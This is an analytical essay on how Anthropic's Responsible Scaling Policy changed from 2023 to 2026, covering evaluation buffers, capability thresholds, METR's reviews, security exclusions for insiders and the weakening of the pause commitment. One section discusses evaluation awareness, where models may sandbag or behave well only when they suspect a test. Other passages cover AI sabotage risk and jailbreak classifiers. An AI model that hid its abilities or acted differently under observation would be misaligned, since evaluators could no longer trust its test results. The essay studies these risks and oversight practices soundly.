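Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. It classed its models at the time as ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set a numerical threshold for self-replication, an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks. It set no such threshold for misuse, and it acknowledged that experts still disagreed about the threats.

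Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute is the amount of computing power it would have taken to train a model if training methods had never improved, so a better method counts as extra computing power. To make the tests give an early warning, Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level that would set off a test and the level that worried it.

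If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, a sixfold buffer means the tests should trigger a warning at 100. In the worst case, a model passes at 99 units and is next tested at four times that, 396 units, which is late but still well short of 600. With only a threefold buffer, the tests would trigger a warning at 200. A model could then pass at 199 and reach 796, past the point of danger, before the next test.

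The arithmetic is sound, but it relies on two things nobody could measure. A model's abilities must grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, and someone must know roughly where the danger begins to set the warning level below it.

Anthropic compared its scheme to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to pause training if a model triggered a test, unless the next level's protections were ready or the test turned out to be too cautious. If it discovered that testers had underestimated the capabilities of a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It also promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below, so ASL-4 tests had to exist before it trained an ASL-3 model.

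### What Anthropic changed, and why

Anthropic keeps a changelog at the end of the policy. The table gives its reasons for changing the testing promises of 2023.

| 2023 promise | Replacement | Anthropic's reason | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every three months | October 2024: test after six months of accumulated improvements | Frequent deadlines crowded out better testing | Open revision |
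| Sixfold buffer | October 2024: informal forecasts | Evaluation science was not "mature enough" | Open revision |
| Fixed tests | October 2024: a reasoned case that the model is far enough from each threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious | Open revision |
| Early self-replication triggers ASL-3 | October 2024: a checkpoint that prompts further testing | Such abilities did not need ASL-3 protection | Open revision |
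| Define next-level tests early | March 2025: review all thresholds whenever safeguards are upgraded | "Unnecessary complexity" | Mostly open revision |

The buffer requirement best fits the hypothesis about overly strict standards. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Anthropic had therefore already failed to supply the proof when it dropped the requirement, citing the lack of a reliable method.

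The other breaches Anthropic disclosed support the hypothesis less. It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Staff also replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, which was a breach under one reading of an ambiguous clause. Anyone inside the company could have checked these promises using the test dates and a list of requirements. Anthropic judged that the breaches posed minimal risk and concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. It then doubled the testing interval, a change better explained by limited time than by a lack of proof.

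The self-replication threshold was also easy to measure. Anthropic wrote that it had chosen the threshold as a stopgap while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought such abilities called for ASL-3 protection. This "new knowledge" explanation may well be right, but a sceptic could reply that the company was judging the danger of an ability its own models were approaching.

The promise to define tests early lapsed in two steps. The first was a small reinterpretation in the October 2024 version, where Anthropic promised to check any model past an ASL-3 threshold against "forthcoming" ASL-4 thresholds before deploying it. The original promise had set an earlier deadline, before further training. The changelog does not list this change among that version's notable changes.

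In March 2025 Anthropic openly dropped the promise, arguing that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. Two months later it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, which is when the promise would have begun to matter. The company had predicted in 2023 that accurate ASL-4 tests would be hard to build, partly because a model might be aware enough to conceal its abilities, but it did not give this as a reason for the change. It kept part of the promise's substance by defining a higher weapons threshold in the same update, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme, but it did not define the tests for that threshold.

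Anthropic has since dropped the fixed schedule too. It rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026, and in December it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. No rise in effective compute triggers a test. Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. The weapons thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons, whereas the 2025 version also named radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic doesn't explain the omission in its changelog or in the announcement of version 3.0.

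### Assuming the worst

The October 2024 version contained the most important rule for uncertain cases. To keep a model under the lighter ASL-2 protections, Anthropic had to make a case in four parts:

- a map of the most likely and most serious threats;
- tests giving "strong evidence" that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get dangerous results, even from a version without safety training;
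- an informal forecast of how much the results would improve before the next round of tests.

If Anthropic could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", which meant adding ASL-3 protections and checking that the model did not need ASL-4. In a footnote, the company predicted a "substantial period" in which it could not show that its models were close to a threshold but also could not rule out the risk.

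This requirement was arguably stricter than the one in 2023, because Anthropic now had to argue that a model was safe enough instead of waiting for a test to detect a dangerous capability. But the consequence of failing was milder than under the Delaney Clause, where a company lost its product if it could not prove the absence of a carcinogen. Anthropic could still sell the model with stronger safeguards, as long as it knew how to build them.

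Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether the case was good enough. This was a weakness in the rule, because they could avoid the default by accepting weak evidence.

### Biology: passing the easy tests

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous material. The company did not claim to have shown that its models could help an amateur build a weapon. In the announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) described its approach to such cases as precautionary. Its models had come close to a threshold and it could not tell whether they had crossed it, so it applied the safeguards.

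Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily. A model that fails an easy biology quiz probably cannot guide someone through making a virus, but one that passes may or may not be able to, since the work also takes practical skill and equipment. Anthropic therefore can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

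An uplift trial is supposed to resolve the question. In 2023, Anthropic suggested such trials, with participants about as expert as real attackers. It later supported what it called an extensive trial in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. It published no figures with its announcement, but called the results ambiguous, "especially because the studies take long enough" for more powerful models to appear before they finish.

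The wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle the question either, because so few novices succeeded with or without AI. A trial would have to be much larger to help. If 5% of novices succeed without AI and AI doubles that to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. That is more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A company of Anthropic's size could recruit over 800 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work, though cost is part of the problem. Even with enough money, the trial would take so long that customers would have stopped using the tested model by the time the results were ready.

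The default rule meant that Anthropic did not have to wait for an answer. The company says it put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and its current policy commits it to keeping or improving them. But Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that document on a personal blog. Adding safeguards by default is a sensible response to uncertainty about a model, but people then depend on safeguards that also need testing.

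### AI research: asking the staff

In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. It feared that a model able to do such research could speed up progress until nobody could test new models fast enough. In March 2025 Anthropic split this threshold in two:

| Threshold | Ability | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security, and a written case on the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals |
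| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically accelerate progress | At least ASL-4 security, designed to stop states from stealing the model |

Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Once a model could do such tasks, Anthropic had to test for the full thresholds. By early 2026, its models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, meaning they scored so near the top that the tests could not separate a strong model from a much stronger one.

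On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, the same judgment it had reached about Claude Opus 4.5. But it added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Much of the subjective evidence for Opus 4.6 came from a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

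Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected in the first version of its review that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

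Even with the count corrected, the survey is weak evidence. Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same result as fifteen who thought it was 1%. METR also criticised the framing, because the survey's title named the threshold and the table containing the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Following up only with people whose answers implied more risk could bias the results, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. Its earlier experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work, and it especially doubted that staff could estimate the upper limits of a model they had hardly used.

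METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR wrote, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. (Anthropic had the right to veto the review, which was part of a pilot, but removed nothing.)

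The October 2024 policy required Anthropic to treat the threshold as crossed unless it had "strong evidence" that a model lacked the necessary skills. A 16-person survey in which almost a third of respondents at first declined to choose "unlikely" is not strong evidence in any ordinary sense. To that extent, Anthropic relaxed the requirement without changing its wording. In its defence, it described the weakness publicly and did much of what crossing the threshold would have required. ASL-3 security was already in use. At the launch of Opus 4.5, Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 with its decision.

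### How fast is twice as fast?

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy, and by July 2026 the company had no threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's job. There are now two ways to meet the AI research threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress to double its earlier rate, plausibly caused in part by the automation of research. Anthropic says in the policy that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds might be sensible.

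The company has found the second condition hard to define. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic chose the first meaning. Suppose that in a normal year better hardware and better methods together multiply effective compute by nine. Doubling the rate of progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity might increase it much less, since researchers also need computers to run their experiments.

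In July Anthropic narrowed the condition again. Suppose progress would slow from a factor of nine a year to a factor of three without AI's help, but AI keeps it at nine. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because two years at a factor of three produce the same gain as one year at a factor of nine. Under the July wording, however, the threshold isn't met, because the rate has not risen above its past level. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to catch AI improving itself ever faster, and that a steady rate gives no strong reason to expect that.

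Both changes made the threshold harder to reach as the company was getting close to it. Anthropic made the July change openly, giving its reasoning and admitting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The April change is less clear, because the company wrote on its website that the new wording did not significantly change the substance, but mentioned "some substantive changes" in the changelog to match what it had always intended.

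The measurements soon fell almost exactly on the threshold of a twofold speedup. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. Outside evaluators at METR read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

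METR also investigated Anthropic's progress more broadly. Its central finding was that abilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). Readers cannot check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, even for people who could see it.

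Informed people therefore disagreed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, read METR's public findings in November and thought the company had crossed it by then (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

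Anthropic settled the matter in the prospectus for its sale of shares, which Zinner traces through three versions. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had occurred in the past. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November it announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

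The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met if it will "observe or expect" the doubling. This wording helps the company act in time, since benchmark scores lag behind the research that improves them. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and Zinner notes that Anthropic's forecasts were among the material METR could not publish.

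The admission of 2 November bears directly on Anthropic's 2023 promise to notice such changes before they arrived. Anthropic declared this threshold met before it had firm proof, which counts against the suspicion that a company will always find a reason to wait. Its motives are hard to read, though. A prospectus that leaves out a serious risk can expose a company to lawsuits, and Anthropic had already softened the consequences of making the declaration. Under the 2025 policy, dramatic acceleration would have required security against state spies. The current policy lists that level of security as a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit" to following alone. By contrast, EPA officials put off listing pollutants when a listing might have forced them to close factories.

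### Abilities that testers miss

All of these judgments assume that testers saw what the models could do. Outside evaluators provide only a limited check on this, because they often depend on the developer's own measurements. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, METR made a preliminary assessment of the model's research abilities. The main evidence, according to METR (2026), was Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and background information about earlier models. METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a few tests of its own. If Anthropic had failed to bring out some ability, METR would have had little chance of finding it in that time.

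Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that does so could sandbag (deliberately underperform), or behave well only while it suspects a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common, and the models' covert abilities stronger, than the company believes. In its policy, Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always be able to argue its models are safe from sabotage, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

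Evaluation awareness weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. Suppose a harmless model would get a clean result 99% of the time, while a dangerous one that can recognise tests would get one 90% of the time. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the model is harmless by only 1.1 (0.99 ÷ 0.90), so it provides little evidence. If the dangerous model could not recognise tests and got a clean result only 10% of the time, the same result would multiply the odds by almost ten. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a frontier model. A result that reveals a dangerous ability remains informative in either case, because a model cannot easily fake an ability it lacks.

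### When neither safety nor danger can be shown

Every model is either above or below a capability threshold, but testers can't always show which. They can show that weak models are below it because those models fail easy tests. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and the harder ones are slow, expensive or open to interpretation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If so, there will be more models that testers can't place on either side of the threshold.

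METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration makes the problem concrete. The range runs from about 1.3 to 3, and the threshold is 2. (The baseline period is not exactly the one in Anthropic's policy, but it is close enough to illustrate the point.) The same evidence leads to opposite decisions, depending on the default rule:

| Default rule | Figure that matters | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the threshold as crossed unless the evidence rules it out | Upper end, 3 | Crossed |
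| Treat it as not crossed unless the evidence establishes it | Lower end, 1.3 | Not crossed |
| Leave it to the company's best judgment | Somewhere near 2 | Either |

The October 2024 policy used the first of these rules. The current policy uses the third for AI research, because the threshold is met "if we determine" that one of its two conditions holds. In February 2026, Anthropic explained at length that its tests could not give decisive answers, and that this uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. It did not say that it was also changing what would happen when the answer was uncertain. Of all the changes to the testing promises, this one comes closest to a quiet reinterpretation with serious consequences, although Anthropic made the wider rewrite openly and gave reasons for it.

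Part of the old rule remains in the current policy, which has a separate threshold for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them. A system reaches this threshold as soon as such sabotage is "plausible", even if testers have not proved that the system could do it. Anthropic can set the threshold this low because reaching it requires little at first. A developer should make an argument for safety, which "may initially be relatively simple", and strengthen it as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

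## Anthropic's promise to pause if safeguards fell short

Tests can show that a model may be dangerous, but a separate promise determines what the developer does next. In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models whenever it lacked the safeguards those models required. It dropped the unconditional form of that commitment in February 2026. Nine months later it delayed training its next model, although its new policy probably did not require a delay.

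### The 2023 clause

Anthropic set safeguards for each AI Safety Level. Some protected the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company's controls. Others limited what customers could get the model to do. If Anthropic could not put a level's safeguards in place, it had to pause training or delay the release until it could.

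Before it released an ASL-3 model, Anthropic also had to put it through expert red-teaming, which was demanding but possible. Nobody could say what would be enough for more dangerous models, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that affirmative evidence of safety was "generally not possible" at the time. The promise to pause extended to ASL-4 and higher levels, which Anthropic later explained it had deliberately left largely undefined. It hoped to learn more before it reached them, and that governments would by then help with safeguards that one company could not achieve alone.

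The original exception let Anthropic loosen its restrictions, after consulting governments, if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards did not qualify. In October 2024 Anthropic added a wider exception in a footnote. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, but it would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

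### What the promise produced

The clearest product of the promise was a set of classifiers that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed them to comply with the ASL-3 standard. In tests Anthropic published in early 2025, classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Outside attackers competing for prize money spent thousands of hours on a prototype without finding one technique that got answers to every forbidden question. A few people got through every level of a later public challenge, so the classifiers made misuse much harder but not impossible.

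Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, thinks the company would not have built such strong defences without something like the policy. Classifiers affect the engineers who run the product, the staff who handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and the partners who resell the model. Many of these people had other priorities, but a public goal backed by the company's leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is less sure that this goal deserved so much of the company's effort.

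Karnofsky has more doubts about the effect on security. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to protect the weights, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The weights of a large model are a very large file, so a limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. If the file were one terabyte and the limit one megabyte a second, copying it would take more than eleven days. He considers the limits a reasonable bet, but worries that focusing on them drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks.

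The policy also had some influence outside the company. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some developers added classifiers against biological weapons.

### Leaving out the insiders

Anthropic narrowed several safeguards before it had to use them. According to its changelog, in October 2024 it replaced the list of specific ASL-3 controls with broader descriptions of what they should achieve. It dropped a promise that ASL-2 security would guard against distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. For its own staff and sufficiently trusted customers, it replaced the red-teaming requirement with access controls and monitoring. Anthropic gave reasons for each change, and the last is easy to defend because researchers sometimes need to test a model without its safeguards.

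The change of 14 May 2025 was harder to defend because it came eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. The change excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had compromised them.

Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard was meant to address did not call for protection against these employees. Its main fear about weapons was that large numbers of users would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft. It also said that only a relatively small number of employees could steal a model. For the AI research threshold then in place, its main fear was sabotage by the AI itself, which requires no theft.

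The point about jailbreaks is reasonable, but an insider who steals the weights can post them online. Anyone with enough computing power could then run them, and the company couldn't withdraw them. The risk of theft also isn't necessarily low just because few people could steal the weights. If 50 employees could do so, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of doing it in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be about 5%. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic published no estimate of its own with the change.

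Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, accused Anthropic of weakening its standard at the last minute to meet it. Karnofsky's later account gives this accusation some support. He wrote that people inside the company had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required that even a skilled employee with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it had never covered such employees. He believed the company probably met this weaker version even without its limits on outgoing data.

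In Karnofsky's view, the wider standard was out of reach and the narrower one was not very ambitious. Anthropic published the change and a reason for it, but did not say that it would have struggled to meet the wider standard. By the definition used here, that omission makes the exclusion a quiet reinterpretation, even though anyone could read it in the changelog. The exclusion was also a retreat from a security measure that was difficult to build, and had little to do with the difficulty of proving safety.

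### Plans for the company, recommendations for everyone

Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated what Anthropic planned to do from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans apply whatever other companies do, but it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies do not. The table summarises both as they stood in July 2026, in version 3.4.

| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Recommendation for the industry |
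|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply safeguards at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
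| Misaligned AI could plausibly sabotage an organisation that relies on it | Report on abilities, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the AI will not carry out catastrophic sabotage |
| AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment systematically and seek outside review | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, company insiders and the AI itself |

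The last row again concerns insiders. Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold restrict even its chief executive and its most privileged engineers, but this is a recommendation for the industry and not part of Anthropic's own plan.

The recommendations replace a fixed list of controls with a "strong argument". Anthropic said it had found such lists "overly rigid" for future models, since nobody yet knows which controls will work. A developer can make a strong argument without certainty, so the phrase suits the available evidence better than the 2023 wording did. However, it is harder for outsiders to check, because experts can disagree about whether an argument is strong, while an inspector can confirm that a company has installed a listed control. Anthropic acknowledges this and would prefer independent bodies to judge the arguments of all frontier developers.

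Anthropic presents the evidence in risk reports. In each one, it must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. In the August 2026 report, the argument about misalignment, the possibility that models might pursue harmful goals of their own, rests on eight main claims. One is that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Another is that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

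Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance and "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance that a model is badly misaligned and the safeguards would fail to contain it is then

0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008, or 0.8%

The chance of a catastrophe would be lower still, because the model would also have to attempt one and be able to carry it out. Anthropic's policy sets no maximum for this chance. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development should continue.

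A company can argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If rivals' models already created a 4% chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's raised it to 4.2%, Anthropic could point to the extra 0.2 percentage points instead of the total. Five companies could each make this argument about the other four. When this argument plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, its report needs further approval, from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

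Outside review is the other check. Reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their criticisms, as METR did in 2026. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and since April 2026 the trust has had to approve the choice of reviewers. But review is compulsory only if the trust requests it, or if a report covers "highly capable" models (those that cross the AI research threshold) and leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge its conclusions. In July Anthropic also narrowed its promise to show the complete report to its own staff, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

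### When Anthropic must still pause

Version 3.0 did not remove every duty to pause. In an appendix, Anthropic made the remaining ones depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
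| It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Any other situation | No duty to delay |

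This reverses the 2023 default, under which Anthropic had to stop if it lacked the required safeguards. Now it has to stop only if it has good evidence about other companies, whose unreleased models and safeguards it mostly can't see. Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

The duties also leave a large gap. If Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one reckless, it has no duty to delay, however weak its own safeguards are, because it isn't clearly ahead and not every competitor is safe. This is probably the most likely situation in a competitive industry. In April 2026 the company added that it could still pause in such cases and would "strongly consider" doing so.

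### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the rewrite and had argued for it since February 2025. He says causing a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. In 2023 he wanted them to push companies to build safeguards quickly, try out practices that governments could later require, and build more agreement about the risks. METR's original proposal even suggested that a company might continue if reckless rivals would otherwise overtake it, as long as it said openly that its work was no longer safe.

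Karnofsky's main objection to the old policy concerns its higher levels, which staff generally understood to require protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build the protection in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products so much that the effect would be similar. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve little, because competitors would carry on and the tests were too ambiguous for the company to prove to the public that there was a danger worth stopping for.

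The prospect of a pause also affected how staff judged their own models. Karnofsky describes enormous pressure to conclude that a model lacked the abilities in question, or that safeguards were on track to be good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he felt the pressure himself. EPA officials seem to have faced a similar incentive with toxic air pollutants.

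This is the most direct evidence from any AI company for part of the hypothesis. Karnofsky, who worked on the policy, reports that a requirement that could not be met was putting pressure on the evidence before the requirement came into force. The admission is embarrassing for his employer, which makes it more believable, but it is only one person's account, and he had an interest in justifying a change he had led.

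He concludes that a company should set goals that are ambitious, achievable and likely to remain good ideas as circumstances change. Defences against jailbreaks met the first two conditions. Security against states was ambitious, but Anthropic could not realistically achieve it in time. Under the old policy, he says, the company had worked out what would make the risk low and then promised to do it, without first asking whether it could.

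Anthropic now puts nonbinding goals of the kind he favours in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company grades its own progress in public and says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. To check, the company compared the system's findings with those from bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

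That supports Karnofsky's view, since the goal was difficult and the company could measure whether it had met it. But the comparison does not show how many jailbreaks both the system and the bounty hunters missed, so a goal can be achievable and useful without establishing how safe the model is.

### Had Anthropic promised or not?

Many critics objected less to the new policy than to how Anthropic and its staff had presented the old one. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended such policies in an October 2023 post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. When Anthropic revised the policy a year later, it said it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In version 3.0 itself, Anthropic says it had previously committed to reduce risk to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did.

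Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the power to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also says rewriting the policy took a year of hard work, so the company was hardly free to change its promises at will.

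The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. A company that reserves the right to amend a promise has still made one, and people may have relied on it when they took jobs at Anthropic or decided how far to trust the company. But the policy allowed amendments from the start, and Anthropic made the change publicly before it had to act on the promise, which was better than waiting until a model had crossed the threshold.

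Critics also thought that Karnofsky was too quick to treat the lack of regulation as fixed, when Anthropic could have done more to change it. They worried too that a flexible policy lets a company talk itself into whatever it already wants to do. Karnofsky calls that worry fair, but thinks a rigid commitment can also lock a company into something that later turns out to be bad for safety. His account of the pressure on staff suggests that strict rules leave plenty of room for motivated reasoning as well, though about the model itself rather than about how much risk is acceptable.

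### Four causes

Anthropic explained the change in somewhat different ways. In the policy, Anthropic attributes it to a "collective action problem", in which careful companies lose ground to careless ones. In the announcement, Anthropic lists ambiguous thresholds, an "anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements that are very hard to meet alone. Karnofsky mainly blames flaws in the original design, and says the bleak outlook for regulation was already well known by then.

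Ambiguous thresholds alone cannot explain the retreat. When Anthropic faced the same ambiguity over biological weapons in 2025, it added the ASL-3 safeguards, which were practical to implement. It could have done the same again if the safeguards for the higher levels had been equally practical. Uncertainty about a model's abilities became a serious problem for the company only when the default response was a long pause.

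The requirement for much stronger security fits the timing better. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a US research organisation, that describes RAND's highest security level, meant to protect against the most capable states, as "currently not possible". A standard can therefore demand too much performance as well as too much evidence. Under the Delaney Clause the obstacle was proof, whereas here the company would have struggled to build the protection.

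Competition made Anthropic unwilling to keep a requirement that was already difficult. If every frontier developer had agreed to wait for better security, a pause would have put Anthropic at far less of a disadvantage. The company also kept the safeguards it could already manage and dropped the promise that could have lost it its position, as we would expect if competition was the reason. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would pause while reckless rivals carried on, "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast that readers could not check.

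Politics mattered mainly because the 2023 plan relied on governments to impose similar requirements on all developers before models reached the higher levels. Some governments began to require published safety frameworks, but none of the laws that Anthropic mentions would have made its rivals pause. A change in the political climate cannot by itself explain why Karnofsky found the requirements unreasonable, but a law that bound all developers could have made them reasonable.

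One way to avoid the conflict was to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy. Anthropic wrote that it could have done this, but that it would have undermined the policy's "intended spirit". It would also have quietly reinterpreted the policy on a large scale. Anthropic instead revised the pause commitment openly, although it had been less candid about the insiders nine months earlier.

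### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights and "the quality of its alignment". Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects that included alignment.

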